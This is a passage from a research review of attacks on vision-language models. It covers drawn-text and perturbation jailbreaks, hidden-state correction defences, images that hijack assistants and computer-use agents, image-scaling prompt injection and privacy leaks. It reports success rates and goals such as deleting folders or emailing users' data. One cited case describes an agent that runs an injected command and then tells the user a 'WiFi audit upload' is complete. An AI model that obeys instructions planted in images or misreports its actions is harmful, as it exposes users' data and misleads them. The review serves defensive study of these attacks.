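Zou and colleagues compared typed requests from MM-SafetyBench with versions that moved the harmful content into a picture. The picture was a generated image related to the request, the harmful words drawn as text, or a combination of the two. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

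| Model | Typed request | Related picture | Drawn text | Picture and drawn text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 69.3% | 70.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 72.4% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 46.6% | 43.3% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 49.2% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

On average, drawn text raised compliance by 19 to 25 percentage points, while a related picture made little difference. The effects varied widely by topic. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 10.2% of requests about illegal activity when they were typed, 25.1% with a related picture and 70.3% with drawn text. For malware, the related picture reduced compliance from 59.6% to 18.8%, perhaps because a picture can't express such a request precisely.

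FigStep succeeded in 62.4% of cases on LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 12.5% on MiniGPT-4, although MiniGPT-4 was slightly more vulnerable to the other drawn text. The wording and layout of the text evidently matter, as well as its presence in an image.

### The gap between text and images in safety training

The usual explanation for visible jailbreaks is that a language model's training to refuse harmful typed requests may not carry over to inputs with an image. Developers take a language model that already has this training, connect a vision encoder, and train the combination mainly to answer questions about pictures. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an image moves the decoder's internal state away from the states for which the language model learned to refuse.

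Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that a model doesn't need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of them with the original picture and 56.87% with a blank one. The rate fell to 5.52% when a caption replaced the picture and to 1.91% with the request alone. The presence of an image thus mattered far more than its content. The difference was smaller on a smaller set of prompts that people had written to jailbreak text models, where the rate was 21.52% with a picture and 12.73% with the prompt alone.

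They then tried to reverse the shift. If h(request, picture) is the decoder's hidden state at the last input token, the corrected state is

h* = h(request, picture) + α × [h(request) − h(request, blank picture)]

where α sets the strength of the correction. The part in brackets is the difference that a picture without content makes. Correcting each request separately reduced the unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, while accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.03% to 66.14%.

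This is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears. When the picture is blank and α is 1, the formula gives exactly the text-only state, so naturally the text-only refusals return. The experiment shows that restoring these states restores refusals, but not that the picture had moved them in a direction related to safety.

To find that direction, Zou and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for unsafe text requests from the average for safe ones, and called the difference s. For each request with a picture, they also measured m, the shift in the hidden state when the picture replaces a caption. The picture and caption have similar content, so m mainly reflects the change from text to image.

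On average, m had a cosine similarity with s above 0.7 for harmful requests that succeeded and below 0.2 for those that failed, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. A classifier trained to separate safe from unsafe text requests also labelled about 70% of unsafe requests with pictures as safe. Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along s:

h* = h(request, picture) − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] × s

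For example, if s points along the first axis and m is (3, 4), the correction removes the 3 and keeps the 4. This is meant to remove the false impression of safety while keeping what the model has learned from the picture. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC reduced the success rate of drawn-text attacks from 69.3% to 39.7% and that of FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%, with almost no loss on general visual tests.

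Captioning may account for much of this improvement. A caption of a picture with text drawn in it is likely to repeat the harmful words, and ShiftDC sets the safety-related part of the state to the value it has with the caption. ECSO, an older defence that converts the picture into text, reduced the same two rates to 43.0% and 9.7%. The small difference between the two defences suggests that the language model refuses mainly because it now receives the request in words.

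How much information about safety the image removes is also uncertain. Zou and colleagues trained classifiers directly on requests with pictures, and these separated safe requests from unsafe ones with only about 65% accuracy. By contrast, *JailBound* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports perfect separation at every layer tested, using labels based on the model's own judgment of safety.

### The shift can go either way

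If an image always made requests seem safer, adding one should always reduce refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a plain white picture to typed requests that never mentioned it. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

The white picture clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 settings, making them stricter in 10 and more permissive in 7. With the picture, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests, up from 40.0%, while one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of the harmful requests, down from 61.8%. In all 14 settings where refusal rates clearly changed for both kinds of request, the two rates moved in the same direction. The picture therefore mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse, and had less effect on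 how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the white picture. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the comparison was possible. To test whether a shift in the hidden state was responsible, Zhang and colleagues added the average change the picture made at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B to requests without a picture. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting the same change from requests with a picture reduced refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect, so the shift explains about half of the picture's effect in this model, but in this case it increases refusals.

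Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the direction differs, but their results suggest that training is the reason. The LLaVA version that became more permissive had no safety training with images. Another version of the same model, fine-tuned on a mixture that included safety examples with images, became stricter, refusing 95.4% of the harmful requests, up from 87.2%. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with different later training also moved in opposite directions. The models in each pair share an architecture, so connecting an encoder to a language model cannot by itself determine the direction.

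Safety training can also leave gaps between tasks that all involve images. One such task is *visual grounding*, which means locating something in a picture, for example by marking the object a request describes. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's internal states were closer to refusal for harmful questions about a picture than for matching grounding requests. Fine-tuning a second model, VisionReasoner, on safety examples raised its score for harmful grounding requests from 0.08 to 0.49, where higher scores are closer to refusal. The score for harmless grounding requests rose only from 0.04 to 0.11. Missing training thus seems broadly right as an explanation, but the gaps depend on which kinds of request the training covered, and the distinction between text and images captures this only roughly.

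Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed request, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect. The choice of requests explains part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used 472 requests that models refuse with high agreement when they appear as text. This leaves little room for an image to increase refusals, and many of the requests may be too far from the refusal threshold for a small shift to matter. Even so, a blank picture raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals in their tests from 85.6% to 95.6%.

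Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, also kept only requests that each model refused as text, so an image could reduce refusals but not increase them. At three layers in each of five models, they subtracted the average shift in activations that harmless pictures cause, and compared this with subtracting a random vector of the same size. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the shift raised refusals of jailbreak attempts from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting the random vector did not change them. Subtracting the shift did clearly better in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

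The measured benefit depends heavily on how one recognises a refusal. Yin and colleagues first looked for standard refusal phrases and found an average improvement of 41 percentage points. When they used a language model as the judge, which also counted softer refusals, the models were already refusing 81% to 95% of the attempts with an image, and the average improvement was only 8 points. The shift also differed between models. In the one pair they could compare directly, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, the two directions were almost at right angles, and neither model's correction helped the other.

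### Do hidden perturbations and drawn text exploit the same weakness?

Drawn text works as a jailbreak only if the model can read the words and acts on them without the caution it would apply if someone had typed them. Missing safety training explains this lack of caution well, and results from newer models suggest that the gap between drawn and typed text can narrow. Li and colleagues gave ten models a picture with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in it. All ten refused more often when the picture contained harmful text (62% to 100%) than when it showed a harmful scene (10% to 93%). For seven of them, the refusal rate for drawn text was at most five percentage points below the rate for typed requests. The study did not use FigStep's layout, so it doesn't show that FigStep no longer works.

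A hidden perturbation can undo a refusal without conveying the harmful request itself. In the AdvBench experiments by Wang and colleagues, the request was in the typed prompt, where safety training is most effective. Phi3 refused more than 99% of these requests when an ordinary image was attached, so its refusals had carried over to inputs with images. A perturbation of 4/255 still removed almost all of the refusals, so a lack of safety training on images cannot be the whole explanation.

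The two attacks may nevertheless defeat the same refusal mechanism. Li and colleagues found an average of 88 neurons per model, fewer than 0.01% of the total, that strongly influence refusals of typed requests. Disabling them reduced refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral prompt by 20 points. Refusals of text and of pictures therefore depend partly on the same neurons. The attacks could still exploit different defects. Text drawn in an image might fail to activate these neurons, while a perturbation might suppress them after the typed request has activated them.

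One way to find out would be to apply the same correction to both attacks. Liu and colleagues tested their correction on harmless, blank and noisy pictures, and Zou and colleagues tested theirs on related pictures and drawn text. Neither group tested images optimised to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Yin and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the corrected direction could search for an image that hardly moves the model along it. If such images still worked, the shift that explains visible jailbreaks would not be necessary for hidden ones.

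## Hijacking: images that replace the user's instructions

Vision-language models cannot reliably distinguish content they should read from instructions they should obey. A user who asks an assistant to summarise a web page, for example, doesn't want it to follow instructions on the page. The decoder receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the visual tokens as one sequence, and attention applies the same formula to all of them. Chat formats mark where the user's turn begins and ends, but the image usually sits inside that turn, and only training teaches the model which parts to obey. Jain and colleagues observe that models often treat the contents of an image as authoritative.

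A model that ignored every instruction in an image would be less useful, because people photograph forms and assembly guides and ask for help following them. Refusal training does little against hijacking, because a hijacker may want the assistant to do something it should do when the user asks, such as send an email or open a website.

### Forcing a sentence from part of the image

Bailey and colleagues had in mind a personal assistant that browses the web for its user. They used Behaviour Matching with a target sentence that recommended a download from a malicious website. In some tests they limited how much each pixel value could change. In others they used patches, which are squares where the attacker chooses the pixels freely while the rest of the image stays unaltered. A patch is closer to what an attacker could do by controlling one picture on a web page. The table gives the share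 of unseen instructions for which the model produced exactly the target sentence.

| What the attacker may change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All pixels, by up to 2/255 | 0% |
| All pixels, by up to 4/255 | 94% |
| All pixels, by up to 8/255 | 99% |
| Fixed square, 3% of the image | 0% |
| Fixed square, 7% of the image | 95% |
| Fixed square, 13% of the image | 100% |
| Movable square, 29% of the image | 0% |
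| Movable square, 51% of the image | 98% |

When the square's position was random in every training example and test, the attacker needed about seven times the area. This is probably because the encoder cuts the picture into a fixed grid and adds a code for each position, so the same pixels produce different vectors when they move. The movable patches also came to contain recognisable objects and pieces of text, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that these features cause the hijacking. If so, a patch that has to work in any position relies partly on content that a person can also see.

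The optimised text used for comparison rarely produced the sentence alone, but most of its outputs contained it followed by a few wrong tokens. A test that allowed extra tokens would therefore have narrowed the gap between image and text.

### Why a false belief is harder to induce

Bailey and colleagues tried to use images to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. The success rate rose slowly with the perturbation budget, from 10% at 16/255 to 40% at 32/255, 70% at 64/255 and 85% with no limit. The written instruction that the images were meant to imitate worked on every test question.

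An image can produce a fixed sentence by making the decoder ignore the question, since the output is the same whatever the user asks. If the image is meant to instill a false belief about the tower's location, the output still has to depend on the question. The model must process the question, determine whether the location affects the answer, and combine the false location with facts about Rome. It did this with the least constrained images. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber, which the written instruction had not mentioned.

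Ordinary prompts also provide little signal for the search, so Bailey and colleagues supplemented the 52,000 prompts from Alpaca with 30,000 requests for the model to repeat its previous sentence. A better search might achieve more with a small budget.

### Switching the task

Wang and colleagues tested whether their attack, VMA, could make a model perform a different task from the one the user requested. They used 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO and three tasks: answering a question, classifying the picture and writing a caption. Each cell of the table gives the success rate with the unaltered image, then the rate with a perturbation of 4/255.

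| Requested task and attacker's task | LLaVA | Qwen2-VL | Phi3 | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, replaced by classification | 33.3% → 76.3% | 42.9% → 86.3% | 35.2% → 90.1% | 34.8% → 88.0% |
| Question, replaced by caption | 32.0% → 66.9% | 42.0% → 74.3% | 38.3% → 86.9% | 36.5% → 79.6% |
| Classification, replaced by caption | 40.7% → 97.3% | 24.1% → 85.5% | 81.4% → 97.6% | 67.6% → 96.3% |

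The high baselines weaken these figures. In the last row, Phi3 reached 81.4% without any attack, so the perturbation added only 16 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to natural overlap between the tasks, since a model asked to classify a picture may reply with a sentence that resembles a caption. They also asked GPT-4o only whether the answer failed to match the user's request, not whether the model had carried out the attacker's task, so an irrelevant answer would count as a success.

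LLaVA was the least affected model in the two hijacking tests that started from a question, but it did worst on jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that the two failures are fundamentally different. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because in the third hijacking test the attack succeeded more often on LLaVA than on any other model except Phi3. On jailbreaks, LLaVA stood out mainly for complying when the image was unaltered, which does not show that it is unusually sensitive to perturbations.

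### Agents that act on screenshots

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer for its user. It receives a screenshot and writes its next action as text, which a parser converts into clicks, keystrokes or commands. The agent then repeats the process with a new screenshot. If an image can force the model to write a valid command, the computer may carry it out.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents built on Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for software that operates Windows. They perturbed about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a picture posted on social media. The attacks aimed to make the agent either run a short program that exhausts the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. The search for a perturbation had to account for screenshot resizing and for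 software that draws numbered boxes around buttons and links before the model receives the image.

Aichberger and colleagues found that a patch optimised for one request and one screen layout always worked on that pair but never on a new layout. They then optimised patches over 12 requests and 12 layouts. Under greedy decoding, these patches produced the exact target program for every unseen combination of request and layout. When the model sampled its tokens at random, they succeeded in 75% to 90% of cases. With different software for labelling the screen, the success rate under greedy decoding ranged from 40% to 98%.

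The patches could also take effect in the middle of a task. Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, which it first had to open in a browser. On unseen layouts, the patches succeeded in 67% of cases for the memory program and 42% for the website, again under greedy decoding. But a patch optimised for three Llama models failed on a fourth.

In these rates, an attack counts as a success when the model writes the target program. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked whether the command also took effect on the computer. They combined 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder, with two web pages, four harmless tasks and five open models, which gave 600 cases. They optimised the patches separately for each model with a budget of about 32/255.

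| Model | Target text produced | Accepted as the target action | Intended effect on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the target text every time but never caused the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found malformed commands, misplaced clicks and agents that returned to the user's task. They appear to have measured the target text on stored screenshots but the later stages on live pages, where rendering, cropping and compression alter the patch. This difference probably explains part of the first drop.

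The harmless tasks may have made the attack easier, because all four required the agent to open a terminal, which was also the first step of every malicious goal. In one successful case, the agent ran the attacker's command and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the attack.

Position mattered as much as it had for Bailey and colleagues. In a separate test, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. Aichberger and colleagues' patches did work on new layouts, but they stayed in place while the rest of the screen changed. A third party who relies on a hidden perturbation therefore has to know or guess both the user's model and where the picture will appear on the screen.

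### Instructions in plain sight

An attacker who writes the instructions as ordinary visible text needs neither piece of knowledge. A person would usually notice such text, but people delegate tasks to agents so that they don't have to watch. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) has 306 test cases built on imitations of five online services. The attacker's instructions, such as to upload a private file or delete data, appear in pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news sites and in messages on the other two.

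The tests covered two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents had full access to a machine and worked from screenshots, while browser agents could act only on web pages. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent had completed the malicious task. The table gives the completion rates for some of the agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
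| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

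Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may not hold for current agents. The browser results are also weak evidence about vision, because those agents could read the same instructions in the page's HTML. DeepSeek-V3 accepts no images, yet it completed at least three-quarters of the malicious tasks on the sites with pop-ups, so confusing data with instructions is not a specifically visual failure.

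Sonnet 3.7 did much better on those three sites as a computer-use agent than as a browser agent. Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's computer-use framework, which adds protection against injected instructions. But the two agents faced different test cases, and the computer-use agent did worse on Messenger.

Whether the model followed the malicious instruction depended heavily on the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of the email cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something is consistent with the request. The perturbed images that Bailey and colleagues made did not need to match the request, and forced the model to output the same sentence after thousands of unrelated instructions. Visible text seems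 to work by resembling part of the user's task, which suggests that it exploits a different weakness from a hidden perturbation.

### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Attackers can hide written instructions from the user and still deliver them to the model, because software often shrinks large images before the model receives them. If S is an ordinary picture and T a small picture containing the instructions, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

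scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this is possible because scaling algorithms do not use all pixels equally. When software shrinks a picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64, each new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. The simplest algorithm copies one pixel from each block and discards the rest. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels, 1.6% of the picture, determines the entire small image. An algorithm that averages the whole block gives the attacker much less influence.

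Xiao and colleagues used this trick against image classifiers in 2019. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that it worked on the AI assistant Genspark and several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool and Google Assistant. In some of these systems, the hidden instructions led to the theft of user data. SecurityWeek notes that the victim may never see the shrunken image, particularly when using a command-line tool.

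This weakness is in software that runs before the model. Even a model that resisted every small perturbation would still receive the instructions in readable form, and would have to recognise that they did not come from the user.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes a version that adjusts the image after each response from the target, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence is weak. The tests used 20 images and one model, and the success rate is 84.5% in the summary but 87% and 91% in the results. The paper also reports fewer calls to the model than rounds of adjustment, although each round needs at least one call. It counts changed classifications as successes, but these do not show that the model read a hidden instruction.

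Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to hide text in textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, so that it became easier to read as the picture shrank. The attack does not depend on the scaling algorithm skipping pixels. In a separate test, using an algorithm that averages whole blocks of pixels barely changed the success rate, which was 67% instead of 68%.

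In the main test, Zhao and colleagues counted a success only if the model missed the text at 512 × 512 pixels and reported it after the image was shrunk. Across GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded on 58.75% of 300 images at 64 × 64 pixels. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336, the size LLaVA-1.5 already used in 2023. Few systems shrink images as far as 64 × 64, so the attack would seldom work in practice.

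The prompt in that test asked what text the model could see, so the results concern reading, not obedience. Zhao and colleagues tested obedience by placing the images on web pages that agents had to use. Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instructions in 67.7% of cases, compared with a baseline of 37.3%, but took a relevant action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3%. For GPT-4o, noticing rose from 12.7% to 30.3% and acting from 1.7% to 3.7%. If these rates cover all 300 images, the attack added five or six actions per agent, which could be due to chance. When the agents noticed the instructions, they usually did not act on them, so a model that receives instructions and data in one sequence does not always confuse the two.

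## Leaks of private data

Hijacking does the most damage when the assistant has access to information the attacker wants. Researchers call the theft of such information privacy leakage, but they also use the term for three other outcomes, one of which reveals nothing to the attacker.

| Outcome | Where the information comes from | Who learns something new |
|---|---|---|
| Context theft: the model sends out material from the session | The user's conversation, files and accounts, or a private store that the assistant searches | The attacker |
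| Training-data disclosure: the model reveals what it retained from training | The developer's training data | Whoever queries the model |
| Personal inference: the model works out facts about someone from a photograph | Clues in the picture, combined with general knowledge | Whoever submits the photograph |
| Supplied text: the model outputs a private-looking text that the attacker wrote | The attacker | Not the attacker, though another reader might |

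### Copying the user's words

Bailey and colleagues tested context theft on the LLaVA model they had already forced to output a fixed sentence, this time trying to make it output a command that emails the user's prompt to the attacker. An attempt succeeded only if the command was exactly right and its body contained the user's whole text. The body could include extra words, but a wrong command name counted as a failure because the software would not have run it.

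| What the attacker may change | Fixed sentence | Email containing the user's text |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, by up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| All pixels, by up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| All pixels, by up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| All pixels, by up to 16/255 | 99% | 90% |
| All pixels, by up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
| Fixed square, 7% of the image | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed square, 13% of the image | 100% | 79% |
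| Movable square, 51% of the image | 98% | 0% |
| Movable square, 80% of the image | 99% | 36% |

The dip at 8/255 must come from the search, not from the larger budget. With no limit on how much the pixels could change, both attacks succeeded every time.

Copying is harder because the attacker doesn't know the user's text in advance. Unlike an image that forces a fixed sentence, one that steals the prompt can't simply make the decoder ignore it. The image has to stop the model from acting on the user's request, yet still let the user's words determine most of the output. If the user's text has tokens c₁ to cₙ, the probability of a successful theft is

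P(opening of the command) × P(c₁ | opening) × … × P(cₙ | opening, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁) × P(closing of the command)

where every term also depends on the image and the prompt. The same pixels must make "Please" likely for one user and "Write" for another, and must end the copy at the right point. Longer texts are also riskier to copy, as with any long target. The texts in this experiment were instructions from Alpaca, so the success rates may not hold for a long email history.

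The attack depended little on the wording of the command. Bailey and colleagues repeated it at 32/255 with five other pictures, replacing the email command with random dictionary words placed before and after the user's text, and the average success rate was 90%. Optimised text without an image never succeeded. It often made the model output pieces of the command, but the model did not fill in the command correctly.

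*Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found it difficult to make a model copy private data. The researchers altered pictures to make LLaMA Adapter answer the user's question normally and then add a command, which chat software would execute without displaying it. They tried five commands on three pictures. For questions about the picture, the model reproduced a command to delete all email exactly in 90% to 98% of cases, depending on the picture. Another command loaded an image from the attacker's server using a web address that contained the user's conversation, so fetching the image would send the conversation to the attacker. The model produced this command exactly in only 0% to 10% of cases.

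The need to copy the user's text explains only part of this gap. The model reproduced a long command to book a ticket in at most 44% of cases, even though the command was the same for every user. Length and unusual punctuation evidently make a target harder to reproduce, and the web address also required the model to encode the user's text in a special format.

An attacker can steal private data without copying a conversation exactly, however. Some of the same researchers later optimised prompts that make a model pick out personal details from a conversation and put only those in the web address. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack always triggered the right command on LeChat, Mistral's chat product, and that about 80% of the personal information it sent was correct. The prompts used on LeChat were unreadable text. The researchers tested images only on a model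 they ran themselves.

### Theft by readable instructions

Attackers can also steal data with images that contain readable instructions. Trail of Bits attacked Google's Gemini command-line tool with an image that, when the software shrank it, revealed instructions to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool was connected to other services through Zapier, with a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user.

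*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a similar case with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user asked it to summarise the action items in a picture of a project plan and handle anything urgent. Text added to the picture presented a command as company IT policy. The agent ran the command, which sent out the computer's Wi-Fi data, and told the user that a "WiFi audit upload" was complete. This single case doesn't show how often the attack works. The user's request probably helped it succeed, because it made an instruction in the picture look like part of the task.

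The user can also be the attacker if the assistant searches a private store on the operator's behalf. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that compare a submitted image with stored ones, pass the closest matches to a model and return an image as the answer. Their submitted picture contained a written instruction to copy the stored image, while the request they typed was harmless. They made each new query by blending one of their own images with one they had already recovered, which moved the query's vector towards parts of the store they had not yet reached. With 2,500 queries, they reconstructed up to 611 different radiology images.

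Instructions placed in the image worked about as well as typed ones. The weakness therefore does not depend on small pixel changes, but on the model disclosing the data it retrieves when instructed to. Placing the instruction in the image helps an attacker avoid filters for malicious instructions, which usually check only the typed text.

### A profile that the attacker wrote

Wang and colleagues say their attack, VMA, can cause privacy breaches. They tested this on 438 images from MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for removing private information from models. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded in 71% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

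In the printed examples, LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL output the same personal profile word for word. Four models from different developers would not produce identical wording from memorized data about a person, so the profile must have come from the target text, which the attacker had to write before the search could begin. The attacker therefore learned nothing, even if the profile was accurate. The same method makes models output strings of random tokens, so getting a model to output a particular text is not evidence that the model had memorized it.

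The test does show that a perturbed image can override a refusal to give personal details. To turn this into a leak, an attacker could optimize the image to produce only the opening of an answer, as in a jailbreak, and let the model supply the details. A researcher would have to check those details against facts that were not in the target text, since the model might invent them.

A supplied profile can still lead a user to believe false claims about a real person if an assistant presents it as its own answer. This harm comes from inaccuracy, not a breach of confidentiality.

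### What a photograph gives away

An attacker can infer personal facts from an unaltered image if the model answers the question. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photographs from Reddit, most of which did not show the user who had posted them. They inferred facts about the user from each picture by hand and discarded any that the user's recent comments contradicted, which left 554 facts. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory wall suggests that the occupant lives in Wisconsin.

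The best of seven models, GPT-4V, inferred 77.6% of the facts correctly. Its accuracy was 87.0% for place of residence, 74.4% for age and 46.3% for income. The residence figure counts answers that named only the right country. It fell to 58.4% when the researchers required the right state or city wherever the picture revealed it. Letting the model zoom in on details raised the stricter figure by 6.5 points.

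The researchers kept only facts they could infer from the pictures, so these rates do not mean that three-quarters of ordinary photographs reveal private facts about their owners. The speed and low price may matter more than the accuracy, since GPT-4V processed the whole collection in five minutes for $12, while the researchers had needed about 40 hours.

Refusals offered little protection. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked directly, GPT-4V declined 54.5% of the questions on safety grounds and answered 20.6% of them correctly. When they presented the task as a guessing game, refusals fell to 1.2% and accuracy rose to 76.0%. With further hints on how to reason, the model never refused. The drop in refusals explains only part of the improvement. When asked directly, the model correctly answered fewer than half of the questions it did not refuse, so the new prompt must also have made it more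 willing or better able to guess.

Later models can locate photographs much more precisely. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 models and found that most were better than non-experts at working out where pictures were taken, including selfies from private settings. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that stated the location. They had the model list visual clues before narrowing down the location from region to street.

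| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.71% | 58.48% | $0.173 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.95% | 48.38% | $0.117 |

General features such as vegetation and terrain mostly helped the models find the region, while small local details let them find the street. When Shi and colleagues edited a few of these details to suggest another place, Gemini 3 Flash located only 3.81% of the photographs within 1 km. The precise location therefore came mostly from what the picture showed, not from memory of that photograph.

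Several photographs of a person can reveal more than a single photograph can. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) uses collections of pictures to infer traits such as health conditions and psychological characteristics.

Current models reliably refuse some personal questions. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a Gemini model refused 92% of requests to compare people's sexual orientation from their faces, and a GPT model refused 91%. The models typically explained that appearance does not reveal sexual orientation. If so, an answer would have been a guess, not a leak. Reading out personal data printed in an image is a simpler task, but the result still depends heavily on how the request is worded. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) reports that changing the prompt alone shifted attack success by up to 48 percentage points.

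The attacker here is the user, who could presumably perturb a photograph to stop a model from refusing to infer personal facts, but who can also reword the question or switch to a model that refuses less. Perturbations are more useful to the person in the photograph. *PrivMark* (2026) perturbs pictures before anyone shares them, so that models do not reveal attributes such as age, race and weight.

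### What models retain from training

Researchers test for retained training data in two ways. In an extraction test, they try to make the model output the data. In a membership inference test, they ask whether a particular item was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model treats it as more familiar than comparable items.

*Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on images that showed a person's "favourite number", a stand-in for something like a social security number. They chose a harmless number so that refusals would not hide what the models remembered. The training task did not involve the numbers, and direct attempts to extract them almost always failed.

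The researchers then put either the person's real number or someone else's on the image and compared the model's loss in the two cases. This gave much stronger evidence that the model had retained the numbers. But the test requires a candidate number, so it is easier to use for confirming a suspected number than for finding an unknown one, unless the secret is so short that an attacker could try every possibility.

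Extracting training data has worked better on models that answer questions about scanned documents. *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (2024) found that these models could repeat answers from their training documents even after the researchers removed the relevant part of the page.

Membership tests can also use corrupted images, because corruption affects training images differently from new ones. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, compare the encoder's vectors for an image and a corrupted copy. When they cannot access the encoder, they compare the model's text outputs instead.

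These experiments alter images to measure what a model remembers. None of them involves searching for a perturbation that makes the model output a chosen text. Such a search would be a poor way to extract unknown data, because the attacker has to write the target text first. An image that forces only the opening of an answer might still lead a model to continue from memory, but none of these experiments tested this.

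Context theft is therefore the only one of the four outcomes where the target-text method has been shown to give an attacker private information they did not already have. VMA's privacy test is better understood as another example of forced output. The claim that one method can produce all six failures still holds, but the evidence for privacy leakage comes from Bailey and colleagues' attack.

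## False descriptions, hallucination and the vision encoder

A perturbation can cause a false description in two ways. It can force particular words, as a hijacking image does when it makes the model produce the same sentence after every instruction. It can also change the visual tokens so that they represent a different scene, which the decoder then describes correctly. Tokens that represent a different scene point to a weakness in the vision encoder, but a perturbation that forces particular words could exploit a weakness anywhere in the model.

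### Denying that an object is there

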